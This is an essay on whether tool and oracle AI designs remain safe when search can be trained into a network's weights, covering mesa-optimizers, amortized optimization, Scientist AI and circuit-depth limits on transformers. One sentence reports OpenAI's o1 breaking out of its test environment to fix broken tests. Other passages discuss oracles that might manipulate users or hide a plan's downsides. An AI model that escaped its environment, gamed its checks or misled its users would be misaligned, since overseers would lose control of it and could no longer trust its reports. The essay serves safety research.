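# Do AI systems without agent loops stay safe if planning can be trained into their weights?

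## What tool AI and oracle AI leave out, and how search can be stored in weights

Tool AI and oracle AI are two proposals for making a very capable AI system safe by limiting what it can do with its own conclusions. A *tool AI* computes options and shows them to a person, who decides whether to carry any of them out. An *oracle AI* only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system, though still potentially dangerous. Both proposals leave out the *agent loop*, the outer program that lets a system act, observe the result and plan again. A *loop-free design* takes a query, returns an answer and stops.

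Much commercial development has instead gone toward agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a model joined to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, plus the code ("scaffolding") that connects them and lets the model pursue a goal over many steps. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. Without the scaffolding, the same model can still propose the edit, but someone else has to make it.

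Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of tool AI, described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs in a 2012 critique that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints. Both programs first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle as a subroutine that does its calculation, writes the answer to disk and terminates.

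Removing the agent loop is meant to ensure that a person decides whether to act on each answer. An agent can try something, fail and try something else before anyone has looked. In a drug-discovery example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a model sorts chemical structures into useful and useless, and doctors choose which ones to test and then run the trials. Proponents also hope that a system that never acts will not develop instrumental drives, which are subgoals that would serve almost any final goal, such as acquiring resources.

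Researchers are still working on this idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (roughly, what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes to limit the first two while pursuing intelligence.

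Karnofsky's tool, like an agent, calculates the best action. In a route planner, programmers wrote that calculation as a separate step, so they can inspect it or cut it short. If a neural network calculates the best action, it does so somewhere in its trained weights, not in a step that programmers wrote. Removing the agent loop leaves those weights unchanged.

### Networks, layers and passes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (a common one replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and each run from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

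*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a *policy network*, which takes a chess position and gives a probability for each legal move. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers, and every position goes through the same 15 layers, whether it is easy or hard.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one forward pass produces one new token. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, which process all the input tokens in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the result goes to the next layer. Within a pass, information never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. A *recurrent network* instead processes the tokens in order and carries an internal state from each one to the next, so the number of sequential steps grows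 with the length of the text.

The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define it formally in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and trace the longest path through a transformer and a recurrent network. With 50 layers and 10,000 tokens, a path through the transformer crosses at most 50 layers before a token comes out, while a path through the recurrent network can take 50 steps up through the layers and another 10,000 along the sequence.

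### A two-move game, solved three ways

In a two-move game, four boxes hold numbers from 0 to 9, two on the left and two on the right. The first player picks a side, then the opponent picks one of the two boxes on that side. The first player scores the number in that box, and the opponent wants it to be small. For example, the left boxes might hold 9 and 1, while the right boxes both hold 4.

*Search* means generating candidate actions at run time, scoring them and choosing among them. In this game, search takes three comparisons, one within each side and one between the sides. The opponent would choose the 1 if the first player went left and a 4 if the first player went right, so the first player should go right to get the higher score. The comparisons within each side can happen at the same time, but the comparison between the sides needs both results, so the search takes two rounds.

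*Look-ahead* requires less than search. It uses a representation of future moves to choose the present one, but it may follow only a single line. A player who thinks "left, and then I get the 1" and goes right without examining the right-hand boxes has looked ahead but not searched. A *heuristic* doesn't represent future moves and relies only on how the position looks now. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork in chess, where a network could learn from the geometry alone that the pattern is usually good.

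The game can also be solved in advance. There are 10,000 possible positions, so someone can run the search on every one of them (30,000 comparisons) and write the best moves in a table. Playing then takes a single look-up. This is *amortization*: training or preparation bears the cost of the search, and later uses share the benefit. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, states the general form. A problem $x$ has a solution

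$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x),$$

where $f$ scores each candidate $y$. An amortized model $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the solution directly from $x$, and in the fully amortized case it never consults $f$ after training. In one of Amos's examples the model handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The method tends to work best when the solutions vary predictably with the problems.

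A network fitted to the table can use that regularity, but the table itself cannot, because it stores each entry separately. *Distillation* is training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A *search teacher* is a teacher that searches at run time while its student does not.

What the student ends up with depends partly on its layers. Call the left boxes $a$ and $b$ and the right boxes $c$ and $d$. A network with no intermediate layer can only compute a weighted sum of the four numbers. A natural choice is

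$$a+b-c-d,$$

which goes left when the left side has the larger total. It gets the example wrong, since 9 and 1 add up to more than 4 and 4. Over the whole table, however, it picks the worse move in only 840 of the 10,000 positions, and in another 480 it has no preference although one move is better. Its record is respectable for a rule that takes no account of the opponent.

With one intermediate layer of four units, a network can do the whole calculation. The smaller of two numbers is

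$$\min(a,b)=b-\max(0,\,b-a),$$

and replacing negatives with zero is just what a unit in such a layer does. So the network can output

$$b-\max(0,\,b-a)-d+\max(0,\,d-c),$$

which equals $\min(a,b)-\min(c,d)$. A positive result means left and a negative one means right. It makes no mistakes on any of the 10,000 positions. This network works out the opponent's best reply on each side and compares the two, all in one forward pass and with no loop anywhere. Planning of this sort, carried out in a network's internal activations and never written out as text, is *latent planning*.

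The differences between the methods appear when a position is unfamiliar. Suppose someone puts 12 and 3 on the left and 5 and 5 on the right, but the table and the training examples only included numbers up to 9. The correct move is to go right.

| Method | Work beforehand | Work at run time | Result with 12, 3 and 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | None | Three comparisons in two rounds | Right (correct) |
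| Table | 30,000 comparisons | One look-up | No entry |
| Network without an intermediate layer | The table, then training | One weighted sum | Left (wrong) |
| Network with the exact weights above | The table, then training | Two layers | Right (correct) |

The last row shows a favorable case, because training rarely produces weights this clean. A network that only approximates them on values from 0 to 9 may give wrong answers at 12. If the game gains a third move, there are eight boxes, and the natural solution needs another round of comparisons. Enumeration handles this by running longer, but even the exact network has no spare layers for it, and the lookup table now needs 100 million entries.

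Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a shallow circuit can compute any function if it is large enough, because it can use a look-up table that grows exponentially with the length of the input. Their definition of depth therefore also restricts size.

Chess has far too many positions for such a table, but the same method of training a student on a search teacher's output still works. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion scored moves and would have taken roughly 8,864 days without parallel computation. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the scores. Only 14.7% of the boards in a new set of test games had appeared in the training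 data, mostly from very early in the game, so the network had to generalize to the rest. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluation well, though they could not fully close the gap between the two.

Calling their main player "searchless" is slightly loose, because an outer program runs the network on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score. By the definition above, that is a search one move deep. They also trained a version that outputs a move directly in a single pass.

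Language model developers use distillation too, usually with another language model as the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers have produced highly capable models by further training existing ones on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger models. It adds that distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs an existing teacher.

### Chain of thought is a loop

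A language model writes one token at a time, and after each one the program running it appends the token to the input and runs the model again. Many current models use this loop to reason at length before they answer, reading back the intermediate text, or *chain of thought*, as they write it. A 50-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. A model can also search this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reasoning systems that generate several answers in their chain of thought and compare them before choosing one.

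An oracle built on such a model has no loop through the outside world, but it still has one through its own text. So "loop-free" strictly covers a single forward pass or, a little more loosely, one short answer with no reasoning written out first. The difference matters for oversight because people can read a chain of thought but cannot simply read activations. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this depth as proportional to the number of layers in an ordinary transformer. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which increases this depth without adding text.

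### Three questions

To find out whether a network plans within a single pass, experimenters can test it on positions where the obvious heuristics fail, or look inside it to check whether it represents a future move and whether its output depends on that representation. Good play alone doesn't settle the question, because the network that only adds up boxes chooses well most of the time without ever considering the opponent's reply.

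A larger model may have more layers, and a stronger search teacher supplies answers that a shallow rule reproduces less well. Each favors deeper planning in a single forward pass. The number of layers still limits that depth, and training may fail to find weights that plan even where such weights exist.

Giving a harmfully misleading answer to one question might take a step or two of look-ahead, while a scheme that has to survive many surprises would presumably take much more. Some harm may need no planning at run time. If training has already produced a harmful strategy, the weights only have to reproduce it, much as the table reproduces moves that someone worked out earlier.

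## Arguments over whether removing the loop removes the optimizer

Karnofsky's case for tool AI, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, depends on programmers being able to separate the step that calculates the best action from the step that executes it. He thought nearly all software allowed this. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to list possible actions and score them before it takes one, so programmers could always stop it after the scoring and display the results. In his view, a program run this way doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to mislead its user about the scores.

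Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticizing, and had already written against the idea of an AI that only answers questions. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that good answers make up a tiny part of the space of possible answers, so anything that reliably finds them must be a powerful optimization process. He added that such a process must also optimize when it decides what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found the passage vague and replied that plenty of modern software optimizes and still runs as a tool.

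Yudkowsky answered again in 2012. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* lists among his points that tool AI is nontrivial and isn't obviously the way people should or will build a general AI. He argued that a planner for hard problems can't score every possible action, just as a route planner ignores most routes. It needs shortcuts for deciding which actions to consider, and the plan it displays depends on those shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule. The program also needs a criterion for choosing how to explain the plan. If it picks the explanation that will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is optimizing the accuracy of the user's beliefs.

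Neither side denied that a capable tool contains a search, but they disagreed about whether the search is dangerous when nothing carries out its result. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it proposes either killing all humans or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. A person who reads both plans will choose the second, but this safeguard works because the first is obviously terrible. If the plan is a DNA sequence for a new drug, the user can't tell what it does by reading it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out a serious downside or present the plan in the most attractive light.

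A neural network that answers in a single pass fits neither man's description very well. It has no execution step to remove, but Karnofsky's tool also displayed the runners-up with their scores, and a network that outputs one answer doesn't necessarily contain such a list. Yudkowsky's argument has a gap too, because the optimization needed to find good answers may have happened during training. The table in the two-move game, for example, gives the right move every time by lookup, without a search. So his argument applies to the training process and the network together, and doesn't establish how much of the searching the network does itself.

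### Oracles and the demand for agents

Karnofsky complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper treats an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. Several of the usual worries about oracles assume something like this. According to the summary in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests that an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. (An answer can also influence the thing it predicts without any such aim.) Both strategies would benefit the oracle over many questions, so they require a goal that extends beyond the current answer. A network that keeps no memory between passes could carry one out only if every pass pushed in the same direction, either because its weights already contained the strategy or because each pass worked it out again. Bostrom also worried about misuse,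 because even an oracle that worked as intended, with no hidden goals, would give its operator enormous power.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents even if the tools are safe. One reason is speed. If a human check takes half of a trading system's time per decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast, and competitors will drop the check. People can also introduce errors, as in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake.

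Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI is one of its user's resources, so if the user asks for the most efficient plan, that plan may be to let the AI run as an agent.

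Steve Byrnes answered the economic argument in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* by assuming that someone can build an honest oracle and asking whether it would be worth having. He argued that any safe design will face competition from a less restrained one, so people will eventually have to agree on a limit, and oracles are a good place to set it. He thought auditors could enforce a rule that AIs may only put pixels on a screen more easily than a limit on an agent's impact. A rogue employee would probably also find it harder to turn an oracle into an agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. Commenters replied that a person nominally in the loop may make little difference in practice, and Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post no longer reflects his thinking. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) objected to modeling very capable AI as a single rational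 agent. Gwern's essay cites Drexler for the view that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Developers have since built many agents, as Gwern expected, but this is weak evidence about what happens inside a single pass. His point about intelligence is more relevant, as his example of the Go program AlphaGo shows. AlphaGo first trained as a tool, by predicting moves in human games. Playing against itself during training then took it from professional to superhuman level, and the trained network keeps the results of that exploration. AlphaGo still searched at run time, but a network trained this way can also answer one position at a time. So a tool can have many of the benefits of agency if an agent did the exploring beforehand.

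*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs become more driven and behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. However, o1 could reason in text and act on a computer, so the example shows what such training does in a system that still has loops.

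### When training favors a network that searches

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training will produce a network that searches. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a criterion represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search; its designer did the optimizing. Training algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its criterion may differ from the one used in training.

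The four-unit network in the two-move game comes close to meeting this definition, since it computes the value of each side and picks the better one. It is harmless because its criterion covers only four boxes. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about optimizers whose criteria and methods extend to the real world.

For many systems they expect training to do most of the work and leave behind a network of finely tuned heuristics, because developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. They also give a simple model of when this should change. Optimization comes in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that can supply $x$ bits of search at run time costs $f(x)$, and training spreads what remains evenly over the $N$ situations.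 Run-time search, by contrast, can go entirely into the situation at hand. Training therefore settles on

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If the training required for run-time search rises smoothly with the amount of search, $x$, and the budget is large enough, the best $x$ is the point where $f'(x)=N$. Another bit of search is worth adding until it requires $N$ bits of training. More search is worthwhile when the situations are more varied.

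A single pass can do only a limited amount of search. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of such a limit in this model. It gives the total number of bits each situation receives when $P$ is 10,000, $f(x)$ is $x^2$, and a network with few layers can supply at most 10 bits of search.

| Kinds of situation | Stored heuristics only | Best amount of search | Search limited to 10 bits |
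|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 19.9 |

The depth limit makes search less useful, but training still gains by using whatever search fits. A minimum size for search can change that. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training usually improves a network in small steps, and that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. Suppose any search takes an extra 2,000 bits. With 100 kinds of situation, the depth-limited network gets 89 bits with search and 100 without, so it does better with heuristics. Without the limit, search would still do better, 105 to 100. A depth limit could therefore prevent a search that a deeper network would have learned. But with 1,000 kinds of situation, even the limited network does better with search, 17.9 to 10.

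Other pressures also affect whether a network learns to search. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn in one very long maze, so training that favors simple solutions might produce a maze-solver even if the network only ever sees that maze. Favoring fast computation has the opposite effect, because precomputed heuristics run faster than a search. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Memory favors search because it lets a network save intermediate results and continue later, which the network can't do in a single pass. A network that has to predict people, as oracles trained on human writing do, may need to model how they pursue goals, and could then reuse the same machinery for its own optimization.

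Hubinger and colleagues based these arguments on theory rather than experiments, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also left open whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent but unsafe goal. If it doesn't, a network could be dangerous without being an optimizer in their sense.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In a September 2022 essay, Beren Millidge proposed a distinction that makes this disagreement easier to state. *Direct optimization* works out an answer to the problem at hand, while *amortized optimization* relies on answers to earlier ones. In Amos's notation, a direct optimizer minimizes the score $f(y;x)$ over candidate answers $y$ afresh for each new problem $x$, and with more time it can consider more candidates. An amortized optimizer does its minimizing during training, and it minimizes over weights:

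$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{\star})\sim D}\big[L(y^{\star},\hat{y}_\theta(x))\big].$$

Here $D$ is a dataset of problems with their solutions, and $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded one. Nothing at run time checks whether a new answer is good. Millidge wrote his equations for Bayesian inference. In that setting, a direct optimizer adjusts a trial probability distribution to fit one observation, while an amortized optimizer learns to map observations directly to distributions.

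Millidge expects optimizers that search and amortized optimizers to behave very differently in situations far from any they have met before. A chess program that searches a tree of moves needs only the rules and enough computing power. It can find moves that nobody has ever played, and given more time it can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior. Its main limit is the exponential growth of the tree. An amortized player has to train on millions of games, and in positions unlike those it depends on how well its network generalizes. Millidge doubts that current networks can generalize arbitrarily far.

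A direct optimizer uses more computation to search further, while an amortized one uses it to fit the distribution in its training data more closely. Millidge argues that if that distribution gives little probability to unsafe outputs, more computation should make the amortized system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. He gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI with human intentions. The training data contain no such book, so a perfect model of those data would return what people today might write if they were guessing at its contents.

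Millidge expected early general AI to be a hybrid of direct and amortized optimization, mostly amortized, though he said he was highly uncertain. He also accepted that amortized training might produce a direct optimizer inside a network, but he thought a powerful one would be hard to build with a fixed number of layers, no recurrence and no support for branching. Larger networks or new architectures might change that.

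Commenters disputed several steps in this argument. Some thought he was too confident about architecture, since feedforward networks can represent a very large range of functions and nobody really knows what a direct optimizer requires. Others objected to his point about scale, arguing that developers can predict how error on familiar data falls as a network grows, but not how it will behave on unfamiliar data, which can be unfamiliar in countless ways. Commenters also disagreed about language models that imitate goal-directed people. One took the models' success as a sign of something close to search within the forward pass, and another replied that enough learned heuristics would produce the same behavior.

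The most damaging objection for search-trained networks is that their training data can contain the same harmful solutions a direct optimizer would find. Developers can use computation to generate a dataset as well as to fit a network to it. If the exploration is broad enough, the dataset will include those solutions, and the amortized network will learn to produce them. Removing those examples could be as hard as constraining the search. Staying close to the training data is reassuring only if people know what the data contain. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, for example, would play like Stockfish if it stayed close to its training targets, rather than like the people whose games supplied the positions.

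### Scientist AI and amortized inference

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a system that depends on amortization for part of its safety. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The system carries nothing over from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare the design to earlier oracle proposals. They argue that eliminating either goals or affordances would deal with most risks of losing control, but they restrict both as a precaution.

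Calculating those probabilities exactly would take far too long. To work out how likely it is that wet grass means rain, the system would have to weigh every other kind of weather and the chance that somebody left the sprinklers on. For a scientific question, it would also have to average over every theory that might be true. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a neural network on examples that the world model generates, so most of the computation happens before anyone asks a question. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on one page but strong play takes a large network, and developers can use the rules to generate as many training games as their computing power allows.

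Giving the network a fixed target helps the safety case. Each well-posed query has one correct probability according to the world model, so a network that always reported it could not choose answers for their effect on the reader. With more computation, the network should get closer to the target. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current language models, citing evidence that deceptive behavior increases with scale. They also expect limited computing power to work against theories that need extra calculation without explaining the data any better, which should count against hidden agendas. Hubinger and colleagues' point about fast computation partly supports this expectation.

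But the guarantee applies to an ideal network, and the one people use would have errors. Training might miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Training might also find roughly the right theory but get the details wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, and putting confidence intervals around its probabilities so that a safety filter can reject an action whenever the risk is uncertain. These measures seem better suited to scattered mistakes than to a bias that affects many related answers.

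Amortization also makes it harder to see how the network reached an answer. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's quick, intuitive answers will generally remain uninterpretable. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, internal search is most useful when a system faces a huge variety of situations, as one that answers questions about everything does. A search for good explanations would be harmless and probably useful, but a search using some other criterion could be a problem, and the probabilities alone might not reveal it.

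The proposal also brings back some run-time search. Bengio and colleagues liken a network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is prone to bias and easy to manipulate, so they would let the system spend extra time generating explanations and arguments before it gives a probability. They cite AlphaGo's tree search and chain of thought as examples. People could read the explanations, but a system that does this is no longer purely amortized.

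Users can also supply the optimizer. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the answer. They would use another copy of the system to block dangerous answers, and they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a milder case. Its system only predicts, but the suggested query makes it search its predictions for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer.

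LawZero, which Bengio founded, is pursuing the same aim with its 2026 safety case. Proofs about neural networks are difficult, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid them or depart far from standard training. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests checking the network's output instead. Its proposed "Engineer AI" would have to prove that a design is safe, and ordinary software would check the proof. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so it would matter much less whether the network had searched for its answer or remembered it. The proof would still depend on a correct model of the world, as Scientist AI's predictions do.

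### What the two views predict

If single-pass networks mostly store the results of earlier optimization, they should do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail on problems that need several steps of new calculation. If they also search, they should solve new problems up to some number of steps, which depends on how many layers they have. Chess is a good test case. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without an outer search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

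Behavior far from the training data should also help show which view is right. On Millidge's account, an amortized network will keep giving answers close to its earlier ones, and they will get worse as problems become less familiar. A network that searches internally could remain competent, though perhaps in pursuit of the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained only on mazes with red doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might navigate skillfully to the red objects. This wouldn't prove that it searches, since a learned habit of approaching anything red would look the same in simple mazes. Mazes with unfamiliar layouts and long detours would be a better test.

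In practice, the predictions differ most on the effects of scale. Millidge expects steady improvement with diminishing returns, while Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to make it easier for training to find a mesa-optimizer, if one would help performance. If a search helps only once it is nearly complete, it might also seem to appear suddenly. Comparing small and large models can't distinguish these explanations, because a larger model can both store more heuristics and calculate further. A better experiment would hold the training data and the number of weights fixed while changing the number of layers. If the deeper networks solve longer problems than the wider ones, the extra steps of computation are probably doing some of the planning.

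## What a network of fixed depth can compute: results from complexity theory

Whether extra layers let a network solve longer problems is partly a mathematical question. Complexity theorists study how the time, memory or parallel steps needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input, and some now apply their methods to transformers. Their results describe what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them.

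### Circuits, depth and TC0

A *Boolean circuit* is a set of simple gates that turn a string of bits into an answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Signals only move forward, so there are no loops. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so a circuit's depth corresponds to serial depth.

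A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least some fixed number of its inputs are 1. For example, one threshold gate can decide a majority vote among 1,000 bits. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can decide it too, but if their depth has to stay constant as the number of bits grows, the number of gates must grow faster than any polynomial.

Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so theorists work with a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. TC$^0$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by some family of threshold circuits whose depth stays the same for every $n$ and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^3$. It includes multiplication and division. TC$^1$ is defined the same way, except that the depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$. For TC$^d$, the depth can grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$.

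*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why circuits suit this subject better than the older classification of languages by grammars and automata. Like a transformer, a circuit processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

### What one pass can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in a single pass. They assumed that every number inside the network has at most about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens.

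The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, one piece at a time. A function of $c\log n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 can compute it by holding a table with a gate for each input. Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers, which threshold circuits can do at some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A transformer with $d$ layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)\,d,$$

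which depends on the number of layers but not on the length of the input.

Many easy-looking problems probably lie outside TC0. One is *graph connectivity*, which asks whether a set of links between points contains a route from one given point to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that theorists commonly conjecture that TC0 circuits can't solve it. Another is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. A person can do this by keeping track of five positions, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that this problem is also widely believed to lie outside TC0.

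The assumption about precision is fairly realistic. A number with $\log n$ bits can point to any position in the input but can't store the whole input. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, which is more restrictive on long inputs. Earlier proofs assumed infinite precision to show that transformers could compute anything a general-purpose computer can. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC$^0$ limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so adding bits to each number is unlikely to get around the limit.

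### Covering 16 steps in four layers

A network with 16 layers may be able to follow a path for more than 16 steps. Suppose 17 towns, numbered 0 to 16, lie along a one-way road, and the input gives only the next town after each one. If each layer looks up only one edge, the network needs 16 layers to find where a traveler from town 0 will be after crossing 16 edges.

But a layer can update every town's entry at once. Let $J_0(i)$ be the town after town $i$, and let each layer compute

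$$J_{\ell+1}(i)=J_\ell\big(J_\ell(i)\big).$$

After one layer, each entry gives the town two edges ahead. The second layer combines two of these jumps into a jump of four, the third reaches eight and the fourth reaches 16. (Entries near the end of the road can just stay at town 16.)

| Layers | Reach at one edge per layer | Reach with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
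| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 |

Doubling does more work in total, because it calculates jumps for towns the traveler may never need, but it takes far fewer steps in sequence. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore isn't necessarily limited to that many planning steps.

If the roads branch, the network also has to consider every possible midpoint. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that there is a route of at most $2^\ell$ edges from $i$ to $j$. Then

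$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{for some } k,\ B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j).$$

Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that works this way in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). It uses two layers for each doubling and 18 others, so it needs $18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for a graph with $n$ points. With 32 layers it can handle up to 128 points, and with 80 layers up to about 2.1 billion.

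The construction also needs $n^3$ *padding tokens*, blank tokens that serve as working space. For 128 points it needs about 2.1 million of them, and for 2.1 billion points about $10^{28}$, so a real model would run out of space long before it ran out of layers. Doubling also requires a place for every possible midpoint. This is feasible for a road map, but in chess far too many positions could arise halfway through a line of play.

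No one has proved that a cleverer method couldn't use even fewer layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares layers to rounds of communication among many computers with limited memory. No known method in that setting solves connectivity on sparse graphs in fewer than about $\log n$ rounds, and researchers conjecture that none exists.

### Extra layers, extra width and written steps

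Making a network wider helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even when its width or its number of padding tokens grows polynomially with input length.

They also trained transformers on a version of the cup problem that uses 60 of the 120 possible shuffles, with 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. One set of networks had the same width and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each network they recorded the longest sequence $n$ at which it was still at least 95% accurate. The best results fit the curves

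$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad n=7.2\log_2 w-41.7,$$

where $d$ is depth and $w$ is width. On the first curve, going from 6 layers to 24 extends the range from about 23 shuffles to about 310. On the second, doubling the width adds only about seven. The networks needed 4.8 more layers each time the sequence doubled in length, close to the four layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical construction.

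This is fairly good evidence that training can find a method whose reach grows exponentially with depth, at least for this task. But the networks saw a huge number of examples of a single, very regular problem. For graph connectivity, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that success depends on the right training data.

Chain of thought also adds depth, because each written token adds another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that $t$ written tokens are enough to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, roughly $t^2+n^2$ steps are enough for an ordinary computer to simulate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens on an input of length $n$. Therefore, if the number of written tokens can grow as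 any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in *P*, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

A very short chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute. With a number of written steps proportional to $\log n$, a transformer still can't solve problems outside TC0, but adding the same number of layers lets it solve graph connectivity. One reason is that a written token passes on only a few bits, while a layer passes on a full set of activations for every position.

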